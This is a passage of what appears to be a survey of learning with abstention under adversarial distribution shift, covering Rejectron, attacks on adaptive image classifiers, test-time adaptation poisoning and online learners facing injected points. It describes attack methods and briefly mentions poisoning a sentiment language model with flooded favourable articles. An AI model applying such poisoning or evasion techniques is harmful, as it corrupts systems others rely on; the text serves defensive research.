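The construction runs the TDS learner on parts of P, and a part of a Gaussian is not Gaussian. The equivalence therefore requires a learner that works for every training distribution, so it does not apply to most of the algorithms in the table. It still holds under assumptions that remain true on every part, such as that all points lie at least some minimum distance from the boundary.

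Together with the equivalence between PQ learning and reliable learning, the result shows that abstaining on whole test sets does not avoid the computational difficulty when P can be any distribution. An efficient TDS learner for conjunctions would give an efficient learner for DNF formulas. An efficient TDS learner for halfspaces with error ε could be used to learn intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. Klivans, Patel and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for learning even an intersection of two halfspaces, and that under cryptographic assumptions, learning intersections of many halfspaces takes much more than polynomial time. Before this result, halfspaces might have had an efficient TDS learner for all distributions.

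Noisy labels make it harder to prove such limits. Known lower bounds for learning with noise apply to learners whose error is within ε of the best function's, but the usual definition of TDS learning allows a larger error. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which TDS learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning with noise, so all the known lower bounds apply.

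Klivans, Patel and colleagues also avoided the difficulty for halfspaces. Their learner can request the label of any point before it receives the test set. For a boundary through the origin, it requests labels for random points in all directions, estimates the boundary from them, and predicts only on points far enough away. If the training points cluster near the boundary, a linear change of coordinates first moves a reasonable share of them away from it. The learner repeats this on the points still uncertain until they make up at most about a fraction ε/2 of the training set. With 100 coordinates and ε = 0.05, that takes at most about 1,500 rounds.

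This learner runs in polynomial time for any P and Q, and with high probability every prediction it makes is correct, which is the guarantee Rivest and Sloan wanted in 1988. But somebody has to label the points it queries, which can be arbitrary combinations of coordinates that don't correspond to any real email or scan.

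## Experiments on image classifiers, 2020 to 2026

Neural networks trained on photographs don't meet the assumptions behind the guarantees above, so only experiments can show how well the same ideas work for them.

### Repeated errors and capital letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified URejectron on EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten letters. They used the lower-case letters a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t, because EMNIST has more than 10,000 images of each. They trained on 7,000 images of each letter, 56,000 in all, and kept another 3,000 of each for testing.

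Each of the two test sets had 48,000 images, half of which were the 24,000 held-back letters. In the first test set, the other half came from a repeated-error attack. For each letter, the adversary took the first held-back image that the classifier misread and made 3,000 near-copies, changing one pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256. That half contained only eight visibly different images. In the second test set, the other half was capital versions of the same letters.

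The simplified URejectron runs for one round. It trains a second classifier to tell test images from training images and abstains on any image that this classifier scores above a threshold. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this with a random forest, which misclassified 3.6% of ordinary letters, and with a small neural network, which misclassified 1.3%.

The second classifier can't tell held-back letters from training letters, because both come from the same source, so it rarely makes the learner abstain on them. It can easily recognize three thousand near-copies of one image. On both test sets, with a suitable threshold, the learner had a low abstention rate on ordinary letters and a low error rate on the test images it answered.

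The experiments used SelectiveNet as a comparison. It is a neural network that learns from the training data alone which inputs to abstain on, and it was set to answer about 70% of inputs.

| Images | SelectiveNet's abstention rate | SelectiveNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Test set with capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Test set with repeated errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

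The last figure probably covers only the near-copies, because half of that test set is ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet almost never misclassifies. Even if it had abstained only on ordinary letters, at most 66% of its answers could have been wrong.

SelectiveNet can handle capital letters because many of them look unfamiliar individually. A near-copy of a misclassified letter looks like any other letter, and because SelectiveNet evaluates each image separately, it cannot detect that there are many copies.

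The attack is a very weak test of URejectron, however. The adversary did not try to get past the second classifier, and a program that looks for near-duplicates would also have caught the attack. The neural network misclassifies roughly 300 of the 24,000 held-back letters, so an adversary could have used hundreds of different errors instead of eight. The one-round version also lacks the full algorithm's guarantee. The experiment shows that an algorithm that sees the test set can defeat an attack that no fixed selective classifier can, but it gives little evidence about an adversary who knows the defence.

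### Attacks on the whole learning procedure

Most attacks on image classifiers start from a finished network and search for a small change to an image that makes the network err. If the defender adapts the network after receiving the test images, the attacker has to act before the finished network exists. Such a defense may seem to resist attacks that failed only because they targeted an older copy of the network.

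In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) let the attacker simulate the defender. The attacker runs the defender's training procedure on the current altered test set, looks for changes to the test points that fool the resulting network and all the earlier ones, and repeats. The attacker knows everything about the procedure except the random numbers the defender draws afterwards.

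These experiments measured *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the defender still labels correctly under attack. The datasets included MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten categories. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Defence | Dataset | Robust accuracy, standard attack on a fixed network | Robust accuracy, attack on the whole procedure |
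|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, which adapts the network to each test image using similar training images | MNIST | 97.7% | 0.5% |
| RMC | CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| DANN, which trains the network to represent training and test images alike | CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 5.5% |

A third defence, DENT, adjusts a few of the network's parameters to make its answers on the test images more confident. It had seemed to raise the robust accuracy of one strong network from 58.0% to 78.8%, but the figure was 59.3% under the attacks by Chen and colleagues. Adaptation can also do harm. RMC lowered the robust accuracy of a network trained to resist altered digits from 87.7% to 58.8%.

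One defence that held up was to train a new network from scratch, with fresh random numbers, after the attacker had committed to a test set. This raised robust accuracy from 45.3% to 54.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.6% to 94.3% on MNIST. The training does not use the test images, so the whole gain comes from keeping the final network secret until the attacker has chosen them.

Chen and colleagues also ran the one-round URejectron on photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic signs. It worked as intended against one standard attack. Another produced images that looked almost unchanged, got past the second classifier and caused many errors. URejectron also abstained on every image that the researchers had changed only by making it slightly brighter.

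The abstentions on brighter images would be a nuisance in a car, but they don't conflict with the theory, which limits abstentions only on unaltered points. The errors are more serious. The theorem does not rule them out here, partly because this is the one-round version and partly because the network is far too large for the amount of data. The traffic-sign collection has about 35,000 training images. Even for a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for such a network, Rejectron's balanced guarantee would need about 29 billion training images and as many test images to reach 5%.

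In *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked both of URejectron's classifiers at once, searching for altered images that would be mislabeled and also pass as training data. Their version of robust accuracy counts an abstention as a success on an altered image and as a failure on an unaltered one. URejectron scored 72.1% on MNIST and 14.5% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it scored best with a threshold at which it never abstained. Lower thresholds made it abstain on nearly every image, so an attacker could make it fail by leaving the images unaltered.

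### What changes when the adversary can make only small changes

The attacker in these later experiments can only alter real images slightly, so it is much weaker than the one Rejectron was built for. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) shows that a learner given the test set doesn't need to abstain against such an attacker.

Suppose the attacker can move each test point by at most r. The learner picks any function in the class that labels the training points correctly and does not change its label within a distance r of any training or test point. For example, let r be 0.05 and the target be the threshold 0.5, with no ordinary point between 0.39 and 0.61. If the attacker moves one test point from 0.39 to 0.44 and another from 0.61 to 0.56, the learner needs a threshold at least 0.05 away from both, so it picks one between 0.49 and 0.51.

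The proof rests on one observation. The original of each test point lies within r of the altered version, and the chosen function gives one label to everything within r. It therefore gives the original and the altered point the same label, even though the learner never sees the original. Its mistakes on the altered test set are exactly its mistakes on the original one, where the usual random-split argument applies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

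error rate ≤ (d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

For d = 2, n = 10,000 and a failure probability of 5%, the guarantee is 0.33%, the same as in ordinary learning. Rejectron's balanced guarantee is much weaker, at 7.6%, because an arbitrary test point has no nearby original whose label the learner could rely on.

The theorem requires some function in the class to correctly classify all ordinary points and everything within 2r of them, where r is the farthest the attacker can move a point. For example, with r = 0.05, the attacker could move ordinary points at 0.44 and 0.56 to 0.49 and 0.51, and no threshold between the moved points would be at least 0.05 from both. If no function in the class meets this requirement, the bound becomes twice the lowest error rate that any function achieves at distance 2r, plus a term of order √(d/n).

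Known learners that don't see the test set need the requirement to hold only at distance r, but the number of examples they need grows exponentially with d. For d = 20, 2ᵈ is over a million. As a practical version for neural networks, Montasser and colleagues suggest training the network to resist small changes to the training images and the unlabelled test images together.

### Detecting altered images and classifying them

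Abstention also helps against small changes, but only by a limited amount if the learner is fixed in advance. Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Some classifier withstands changes of size r if and only if some selective classifier withstands changes of size 2r with the same robust accuracy.

An ordinary classifier that withstands changes of size up to r can be made selective by having it abstain on any input within r of a point it labels differently. If an attacker moves an image by up to 2r, the midpoint between the original and the altered image is within r of both. The ordinary classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is within r of the original. If the selective classifier answers on the altered image, its answer matches the label at the midpoint, so it is also correct.

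For the reverse, the constructed classifier takes an image that an attacker has moved by up to r, searches all points within r of it for one on which the selective classifier answers, and returns that answer. The search always succeeds, because the original image is one of those points. The answer is correct because every point searched is within 2r of the original. The search is far too slow to run in practice, so the argument shows only that such a classifier exists.

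The result is still a good check on published claims. If a detector withstands changes of 8 steps on CIFAR-10, a classifier with the same robust accuracy must exist for changes of 4 steps. If the claimed accuracy is far above what any classifier has achieved at 4 steps, the evaluation of the detector was probably too weak. Tramèr used this argument to cast doubt on many earlier detection claims.

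Palumbo and colleagues used the first half of the argument to build a defence. They replaced the exact check for a nearby point with a different label with a standard attack that searches for one. On CIFAR-10, a fixed network had a robust accuracy of 56.4% against changes of 4 steps when it had to answer every image, and the same accuracy against changes of 8 steps when it could abstain. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, a larger network scored 30.7% in both cases. Networks trained against changes of 8 steps, without abstention, scored 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and 18.1% on CIFAR-100.

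### Combining abstention with sight of the test set

The main defence by Palumbo and colleagues, called TLDR, adds the test images. It has two steps.

1. After the test set arrives, train a network to label the training images correctly even when someone alters them slightly, and to give each test image the same label as slightly altered versions of it.
2. Abstain on any image for which a small further change would alter the network's label.

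The supporting theorem has the same error bound as the one by Montasser and colleagues, covering wrong labels and false abstentions together. It requires some function in the class to be right within two thirds of the attacker's distance, instead of within twice that distance. But the learner may then fail to find a suitable function, and is certain to find one only under the older, stricter requirement. The practical algorithm has no theoretical guarantee.

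The attack on TLDR again simulates the whole training procedure, here ten times. It searches for images that the network labels wrongly and that lie far enough from the boundary to avoid an abstention. On CIFAR-10, TLDR's robust accuracy was 85.3% under a simulated attack that ignored abstention and 73.9% under the full attack.

The CIFAR-10 results for different combinations of the ingredients, under changes of up to 8 steps, were as follows.

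| Learner | Abstention rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | none | 44.8% |
| Fixed network with abstention | 38.4% | 63.4% |
| Network retrained after the attack | none | 54.1% |
| Retrained network with abstention | 17.9% | 72.5% |
| TLDR, which also trains on the test images | 20.8% | 73.9% |

Abstention and retraining each help a lot. Using the test images adds only 1.4 points, and in the same comparison on MNIST it lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 97.5% to 96.7%. These results are weak support for the idea behind Rejectron's guarantee. The kind of attack may be the reason, since slightly altered images don't form the suspicious clusters that Rejectron is designed to detect. The second row is also uncertain, because a fixed network with abstention scored only 45.8% in another test in the same paper.

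With a larger network, TLDR reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100. The best published figures that Palumbo and colleagues cite for fixed networks without abstention were 71.1% and 42.7%. These numbers date from 2024 and measure different things, because abstaining on an altered image counts as a success for TLDR. TLDR abstained on 11.1% of the CIFAR-10 images, so it labeled at least 70.5% correctly, about the same as the best fixed network. The improvement was mainly that it gave fewer wrong answers, on at most 18.4% of images compared with 28.9% for the fixed network.

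As the history of RMC and DENT shows, how far these figures can be trusted depends on the attack used to obtain them. Palumbo and colleagues tested their attack on fixed networks with planted weaknesses, and it found the weaknesses between 93.5% and 97.6% of the time. The usual pass mark is 95%, and they concede that a slightly stronger attack may exist. The first version of their paper, *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), also applied Tramèr's check, which gave a ceiling of 79% for CIFAR-10. TLDR's score was then 73.9%, below the ceiling, but its later score of 81.6% is above it. Tramèr's result concerns fixed networks, so the later score doesn't contradict it, but the check no longer supports the score.

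TLDR also takes a lot of compute, because the defender has to retrain a network for every batch, using up to twice the compute of ordinary training against altered images. Palumbo and colleagues suggest spreading this computation over batches about as large as the training set, and they rule out uses that need quick answers. An attacker who simulates the procedure also has to do many training runs.

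### When harmful points change the answers on harmless ones

When a model learns from its test batch, each user with inputs in the batch has some influence over the predictions the others receive. This matters most in *test-time adaptation*, where a deployed model adjusts itself using unlabelled inputs to cope with changed conditions such as fog or a different camera. The adjusted model usually answers every input rather than abstaining on some.

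A simplified case shows how some images in a batch can change the labels of others. Suppose a model subtracts the batch average from some measurement and answers 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. In an ordinary batch the average is 0, so an image with a measurement of 0.3 gets the label 1. If images with a measurement of 10 make up 5% of the batch, the average rises to about 0.5. The first image, though unchanged, then ends up at about −0.2 and gets the label 0.

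*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) demonstrates this kind of attack on ImageNet-C, a standard collection of photographs with added blur, noise and similar defects. When 5% of the images in a batch were malicious, attacks aimed at particular harmless images succeeded more than 92% of the time. A conventional model handles each input separately, so malicious images cannot affect its predictions for other images in the batch.

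What an attacker can do in practice depends on what it knows and which inputs it controls. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies a more realistic case, in which an attacker and ordinary users send queries to the same adapting model. The attacker submits slightly altered images of its own, and success is measured by the model's error rate on the ordinary users' images.

Rejectron limits this risk by training its classifier h before the test set arrives, so injected points cannot change any label that h gives. They can only enlarge the region where the learner abstains, and the theorem bounds the resulting false abstentions. TLDR lacks this protection because it trains the network on the test images. Its evaluation doesn't show how much this matters, since the attack alters each image to cause an error on that image, not on its neighbours.

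## Test points one at a time, with a known clean distribution, 2023 to 2026

Rejectron and the learners built on it need a whole set of test points before they can answer. Some systems already classify inputs in batches, so they have such a set. Goldwasser and colleagues add that a late answer can still be useful. A platform could run its detector for offensive images once a day, have people inspect the abstentions, and block images it had already let through. Recognizing a cluster of unusual lung scans as a new disease would be valuable even some time after the first patient's scan.

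Often, though, the learner can't wait for a batch of test points. Goel and colleagues mention a self-driving car that meets weather or road signs it was not trained on and has to decide at once whether to hand control to the driver. Nobody can supply the road scenes it will meet tomorrow. A doctor with a patient in the room is in a similar position. Filling a batch can also take years. Rejectron's balanced guarantee needs around 830,000 test points to reach 1% when d = 2, so a hospital with 100 scans a day would wait almost 23 years, and more training data can't make up for a small batch.

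### Clean draws and injections

Goel and colleagues therefore proposed a model in which test points arrive one at a time. The adversary first picks a clean distribution and a target function f from the class. Each of the T rounds then has four steps.

1. The adversary decides whether the round is clean or an injection.
2. In a clean round, the point x is a fresh draw from the clean distribution. In an injected round, the adversary picks any x it likes.
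3. The learner sees x and answers 0, answers 1 or abstains.
4. The learner sees the true label f(x).

The adversary may inject any number of points and adapt them to everything that has happened so far. As before, mistakes count in every round, and abstentions count only in clean rounds.

The learner never finds out which rounds were clean. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, considers a learner that is told after each abstention whether the point was an injection. It could then abstain until it had collected n clean points, making n false abstentions, and use those points to estimate the clean distribution.

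Rejectron also had training points drawn from the clean distribution, which the stream doesn't guarantee. Here each test point becomes training data for the next round as soon as its label arrives, so the adversary's points end up in the training data too. Their labels are correct, so they can't remove the target from the version space, but they can badly distort what the learner infers about ordinary inputs. Suppose ordinary points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the stream so far contains 600 of them and 400 injections between 0.90 and 0.91. About 41% of the points in the stream then lie in that interval, compared with about 1% of ordinary points.

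Heinzler gives a more practical example of the same effect. A company floods the internet with favourable articles about itself, and a language model learns to judge sentiment from them. The labels are correct because every article is favourable, but the model learns to associate the company's name with positive sentiment.

It is also nearly impossible to detect an injection from a single point. Rejectron could detect that 80 test points in one gap were too many, but when points arrive one at a time, the first of those 80 looks like any other. The learner doesn't have to detect injections, though. It needs a rule under which clean points rarely lead to abstentions and every mistake, on any kind of point, removes a good part of the remaining uncertainty.

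### Thresholds

For thresholds, the disagreement-based learner is already such a rule, and it doesn't need to know the clean distribution. With clean labels, it never makes a mistake.

Injections can't increase its false abstentions either. An injection outside the gap between the largest known 0 and the smallest known 1 tells the learner nothing, and an injection inside the gap narrows it. When the i-th clean point arrives, the gap is therefore no wider than the one that the i − 1 earlier clean points would have left on their own. By the exchangeability argument from the background section, the i-th clean point falls in that wider gap with a chance of at most 2/i. (Goel and colleagues write 1/i at this step and Heinzler has 2/i, but both arrive at the same total.) The expected number of false abstentions is then at most

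2 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T),

or about 2 ln T. That is about 15 in a thousand rounds and 29 in a million.

This bound holds even against an adaptive adversary. The adversary can use the clean points it has seen to decide when the next one will arrive, but it can't influence where that point falls, which is all the argument requires.

In the background section's example of 600 clean points and 400 midpoint injections, a learner that always answered could make 400 mistakes. The disagreement-based learner makes no mistakes and at most about 14 false abstentions. It abstains on the midpoints without penalty, and their labels help it with later clean points.

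If a learner has to answer in every round, an adversary can force mistakes in proportion to T on exactly those classes that contain threshold problems of unlimited size. The option to abstain therefore solves the simplest version of the problem that makes adversarial streams hard in general.

### Unions of intervals

The disagreement-based learner works on a stream for any class with a finite star number, but intervals have an infinite star number. Suppose the target labels points 1 inside at most m intervals and 0 elsewhere. Let m be 2, and let the labels so far be 0 at 0.1, 1 at 0.3, 0 at 0.5 and 0 at 0.9. A short second interval could still lie almost anywhere, so the learner abstains on every new point. If ordinary points hardly ever fall in the second interval, the learner can keep abstaining for the whole stream.

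Goel and colleagues suggest a bolder rule. If the nearest known points on the left and right have the same label, the learner answers with that label. Otherwise, it abstains. At 0.6, for instance, it answers 0.

This rule can be wrong. If the second interval runs from 0.70 to 0.71, the adversary can submit 0.705, and the learner will answer 0. The labels from left to right are then 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, so they change four times. Two intervals have only four ends, so the labels can't change a fifth time, and the learner will never make another mistake.

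In general, each mistake places a label between two opposite labels, which adds two label changes. Since m intervals allow at most 2m changes, there are at most m mistakes. Goel and colleagues state the bound m in their proposition, but their proof ends with the weaker bound 2m.

The learner also makes few false abstentions. Suppose it abstains on a clean point because the point's two neighbours have different labels. One of the target's 2m ends must then lie between those neighbours. No earlier point lies between that end and the new point, so the new point is the closest clean point to that end on its side. Among the first i clean points, at most 4m can be closest to some end on one side. The learner also abstains on a point that lies beyond all the earlier ones, which adds at most two points to this count. By exchangeability, the learner abstains on the i-th clean point with probability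 at most (4m + 2)/i. For two intervals and a thousand rounds, the expected number of false abstentions is at most about 75. Goel and colleagues state a smaller total, 2m log T, but they count each interval as a single threshold when it has two ends.

The rule does well because it allows a few mistakes that provide a lot of information. But it depends on the order of points along a line, and points in a plane have no left and right neighbours. Other classes need a different way to decide which mistakes are worth risking.

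### Shattering probabilities

From here on, the learner knows the clean distribution exactly, though it still doesn't know the target. (In the rest of this section, d is again the VC dimension.)

A learner that knows the clean distribution can replace the class with a finite list that contains, for every function in the class, one that agrees with it on nearly all clean points. If the target itself is on the list, the learner can always follow the majority of the listed functions that still fit the labels, and it will make on the order of d log T mistakes and never abstain. The method can fail when the target is not on the list. Suppose the target is an interval so short that clean points almost never fall in it. The function that is 0 everywhere agrees with the target on nearly all clean points, so the list need not contain anything closer. The adversary can then inject a point from inside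 the interval, with label 1, and there may be no function on the list that fits.

Goel and colleagues keep the full class and measure how much uncertainty remains in the version space V by ρₖ(V), the probability that V shatters k fresh points drawn from the clean distribution. For k = 1, this is the chance that a clean point falls in the disagreement region. Steve Hanneke had earlier used such probabilities in active learning, where the learner chooses which labels to request.

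Heinzler explains that the fresh points replace the contaminated history. The learner doesn't draw them from the stream, so injections can't distort them. The stream affects ρₖ only through the version space, which always contains the target.

An example with single intervals shows what the higher values of k add. Suppose clean points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the stream has so far contained the 99 points 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99, all with label 0. Any interval that fits these labels must lie inside one of the 100 gaps. Every fresh point could be in the interval, so ρ₁ is 1. But two fresh points can both have label 1 only if they fall in the same gap, so ρ₂ is only 0.01.

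Now the test point 0.505, the middle of a gap, arrives. If its label is 1, the interval lies in that gap and has one end on each side of 0.505. The version space then shatters two fresh points only if one falls in the left half of the gap and the other in the right half, which has probability 2 · 0.005 · 0.005 = 0.00005.

| Version space | ρ₁ | ρ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0.505 arrives | 1 | 0.01 |
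| If 0.505 has label 0 | 1 | 0.00995 |
| If 0.505 has label 1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

So 0 is a good answer. If it is wrong, the learner makes one mistake, and ρ₂ falls by a factor of 200. The disagreement-based learner would have abstained here, as it would on every other new point.

### The level-based algorithm

Goel and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for every class of finite VC dimension. It works at one value of k at a time, called its level, starting at k = d. For each new point x, let V₀ be the set of functions in V that give x label 0, and V₁ the set that give it label 1. At level k, each round goes as follows.

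1. Compute ρₖ(V₀) and ρₖ(V₁).
2. If both are at least 0.6 · ρₖ(V), abstain.
3. Otherwise, answer with the label whose value is larger.
4. When the true label arrives, remove the functions that disagree with it. If ρₖ(V) is now at most T⁻ᵏ, move down to level k − 1.

At level 0, the learner follows the disagreement-based rule for the rest of the stream.

In the interval example, with T = 1,000, the learner starts at level 2 and stays there until ρ₂ is at most one in a million. Suppose 0.505 has label 1, and further injections narrow the location of the interval's right end to a stretch of length 0.0001, while the left end could still be anywhere in a stretch of length 0.005. Then ρ₂ is 2 · 0.005 · 0.0001, exactly one in a million, so the learner moves to level 1, where ρ₁ is 0.0051.

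If the next point falls in the long stretch, one of the two labels would cut ρ₁ to 0.0026 or less, so the learner answers with the other label. If the point falls in the short stretch, the whole long stretch remains uncertain whichever label is true, and ρ₁ stays at 0.005 or more. The learner would learn almost nothing from a mistake there, so it abstains. This rarely affects clean points, because only one in 10,000 falls in the short stretch.

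### Counting its mistakes

The learner answers with the label that has the larger value, so after a mistake it is left with the version space that has the smaller one. At level k, each mistake therefore cuts ρₖ to less than 0.6 of its previous value. Since ρₖ is at most 1 when the learner reaches the level, and the learner leaves once ρₖ has fallen to T⁻ᵏ, the number of mistakes there is at most about

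ln(Tᵏ) / ln(1/0.6) ≈ 2k · ln T.

There are no mistakes at level 0. Adding up levels 1 to d gives about d(d + 1) · ln T, and Goel and colleagues state the bound as d² log T. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the sum is about 1,500 mistakes.

### Counting its false abstentions

The argument for false abstentions compares the sets that V₀, V₁ and V shatter. Take any set A of k points. If V₀ or V₁ shatters A, then so does V. If both of them shatter A, then V also shatters the larger set made up of A and x, because V₀ provides every labelling of A with x labelled 0, and V₁ provides every labelling with x labelled 1. Averaging over fresh clean points for A gives

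ρₖ(V₀) + ρₖ(V₁) ≤ ρₖ(V) + σₖ(x),

where σₖ(x) is the probability that V shatters x together with k fresh clean points.

When the learner abstains, the left side is at least 1.2 · ρₖ(V), so σₖ(x) must be at least 0.2 · ρₖ(V). But in a clean round, x is itself a fresh clean point, so the average of σₖ(x) is the probability that V shatters k + 1 fresh points, which is ρₖ₊₁(V). Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative reaches a level c with a probability of at most its average divided by c. The chance that a clean point leads to an abstention is therefore at most

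5 · ρₖ₊₁(V) / ρₖ(V).

The thresholds for changing level keep this ratio small. A learner at level k has left level k + 1, so ρₖ₊₁ is at most T^−(k+1), but it has not left level k, so ρₖ is above T⁻ᵏ. The ratio is therefore below 1/T, and the chance of a false abstention in each round is below 5/T. At the top level this chance is zero, because V can't shatter d + 1 points. At level 0, the learner abstains only in the disagreement region, where clean points fall with probability at most 1/T.

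Goel and colleagues allow for T rounds at every level, so they count up to five false abstentions per level and at most 6d in all. This bound is looser than necessary because the learner is at only one level at a time. All the levels together share T rounds, so the expected total is at most five, plus at most one more for each level where ρₖ is already below its threshold when the learner arrives. For d = 10, this lowers the bound from 60 to 15.

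Heinzler's thesis checks these results and rewrites some of the proofs, but changes little for a known distribution. In the original pseudocode, the learner still compares the two labels at level 1 and can make mistakes there, but the proof treats level 1 as the disagreement-based stage and counts no mistakes. Heinzler moves that stage to a new level 0 and keeps both bounds. The mistakes at level 1 add only about 2 ln T to the total, so the order of growth is the same. The more serious errors Heinzler found concern a different algorithm, for unknown distributions.

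### One potential for all levels

The factor d² comes from treating the levels separately. Each threshold has to be T times smaller than the one for the level below it, so the top threshold is T⁻ᵈ. With d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the learner may have to reduce ρ₁₀ from 1 to 10⁻⁶⁰ before it moves to level 9, where ρ₉ could still be close to 1.

Goel and colleagues conjectured that the mistakes should grow only in proportion to d, and Blanchard and colleagues later proved it. Their learner has no levels. It combines all the shattering probabilities in one number, the *weighted shattering potential*,

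Θ(V) = 1 + β · ρ₁(V) + β² · ρ₂(V) + …,

which ends with the term for k = d. The developer chooses the weight β.

For each new point, the learner computes Θ(V₀) and Θ(V₁). If both are more than three quarters of Θ(V), it abstains. Otherwise it answers with the label with the larger potential. It needs to update its version space only after a mistake.

In the interval example with β = 1,000, the potential before 0.505 arrives is 1 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,001. Label 0 would leave it at 10,951, and label 1 would reduce it to 61. The learner answers 0, as the level-based learner did. Later, when the two ends lie in stretches of 0.005 and 0.0001, the potential is 7.1. A point in the middle of the short stretch would leave it at 6.55 under either label, which is more than three quarters of 7.1, so the learner abstains.

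**Mistakes.** At the start, the potential is at most 1 + β + … + βᵈ, which is no more than (1 + β)ᵈ. It never rises, because a smaller version space can't shatter more sets. It never falls below 1 either, because the first term stays at 1 as long as some function fits all the labels. After a mistake, the learner is left with the version space that has the smaller potential, at most three quarters of the old one. With M mistakes, therefore, (3/4)^M · (1 + β)ᵈ has to be at least 1, and so

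mistakes ≤ d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

**False abstentions.** The inequality that compares V₀, V₁ and V holds for every k. Multiplying it by βᵏ and adding up all the values of k gives

Θ(V₀) + Θ(V₁) ≤ Θ(V) + E(x), where E(x) = σ₀(x) + β · σ₁(x) + β² · σ₂(x) + …

The sum E(x) ends at k = d − 1, again because V can't shatter d + 1 points. Its first term, σ₀(x), is 1 if x is in the disagreement region and 0 otherwise. In the example, the two potentials for 0.505 add up to 11,012, which is 11 more than 11,001. Of those 11, 1 comes from σ₀ and 10 comes from multiplying β by the 1% chance that a fresh point falls in the same gap.

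If the learner abstains, the left side is more than 1.5 · Θ(V), so E(x) is more than half of Θ(V). For a clean x, the average of σₖ(x) is ρₖ₊₁(V), so the average of E(x) is

ρ₁(V) + β · ρ₂(V) + β² · ρ₃(V) + …

Each of these terms also appears in Θ(V), but with a weight β times as large. The average of E(x) is therefore at most Θ(V)/β. By Markov's inequality, a clean point leads to an abstention with a chance of at most 2/β, and over T rounds

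expected false abstentions ≤ 2T/β.

With β = T, the learner makes on the order of d log T mistakes and has at most two expected false abstentions, however large d is. For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the bounds are 480 mistakes and two false abstentions. Other choices of β give the following bounds for the same d and T.

| β | Mistakes, at most | Expected false abstentions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240 | 2,000 |
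| 10,000 | 320 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |
| 100,000,000 | 640 | 0.02 |

Reducing false abstentions by a factor of ten adds only 80 mistakes. In the last row, the learner has at least a 98% chance of finishing the stream without a false abstention.

The weights remove the factor of d. With β = T = 1,000,000, the term for k = 10 starts at up to T¹⁰ and the term for k = 9 at up to T⁹. Once ρ₁₀ has fallen to about one in a million, the two terms are equally large, and further progress on ρ₉ counts as much as progress on ρ₁₀. The level-based learner would stay at level 10 until ρ₁₀ reached 10⁻⁶⁰. Moving from one term to the next therefore takes on the order of log T mistakes, whereas the level-based learner may need k log T.

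The bound on mistakes holds for every stream, even one in which 999,000 of the million points are injections. It also holds if the adversary chooses the target along the way, provided that some function in the class fits all the labels. The guarantee for ordinary streams without injections is also d log T, up to a constant factor. So with a known clean distribution and the option to abstain, injections no longer change how the number of mistakes grows.

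### How much the learner has to know

These guarantees assume that the learner can compute every shattering probability exactly. Yu and Blanchard call knowledge of the clean distribution a strong assumption in both theory and practice, since ERM does not need it on ordinary data. Estimating the probabilities from clean points instead is difficult because the level-based algorithm has to recognize when ρ₁₀ falls to 10⁻⁶⁰. Edelman and Goel note that a straightforward estimate of what the algorithm needs would take T^O(d) samples. In February 2026, they listed as an open problem whether a number of samples polynomial in T and d could be enough for a broad range of classes.

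A learner that knows the distribution exactly may still be too slow. Goel and colleagues studied only the number of errors, and they left open whether any learner for halfspaces in this model runs in polynomial time, even when the clean points follow a Gaussian distribution.

The mistake bound for the learner with the weighted potential holds whatever distribution the learner uses, because the potential always lies between 1 and (1 + β)ᵈ. An inaccurate distribution only increases the false abstentions. If the total variation distance between the assumed and the true clean distribution is θ, the chance of abstaining on a clean point rises by at most θ. With θ = 0.001, that allows up to 1,000 false abstentions in a million rounds, on top of the two that an exactly known distribution would have given.

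## What an unknown clean distribution costs, 2023 to February 2026

When the clean distribution is unknown, the learner has to identify unusual points using only the stream so far, and the adversary may have supplied most of that stream.

An example with regions on a map shows the difficulty. The target is a hidden address. Each point is a region, such as a country, a city or a street, and its label is 1 if it contains the address. Any two regions are either separate or nested. Two separate regions can't both have label 1, and a region can't have label 0 if a smaller region inside it has label 1. So no pair of regions can receive all four combinations of labels, which means the VC dimension is 1.

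The learner could try to estimate the shattering probabilities from the stream. For ρ₁, it would leave out each earlier point in turn and check whether the other labels determine the missing one. Goel and colleagues point out that this estimate is correct on average if every point is clean, but that injections can make it arbitrarily inaccurate. Suppose the clean points come from only ten streets, all of which the learner has seen many times with label 0, so the next clean point is certain. If the stream so far contains 500 clean points and 500 other streets that the adversary injected once each, also with label 0, the estimate is 50%, because each injected street would be uncertain without its own label.

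The adversary can also make the estimate too low. For each clean street with label 0, it can inject the surrounding neighbourhood with the same label. The neighbourhood's label then determines the street's label, so the street no longer looks uncertain when the learner leaves it out.

### Classes of VC dimension 1

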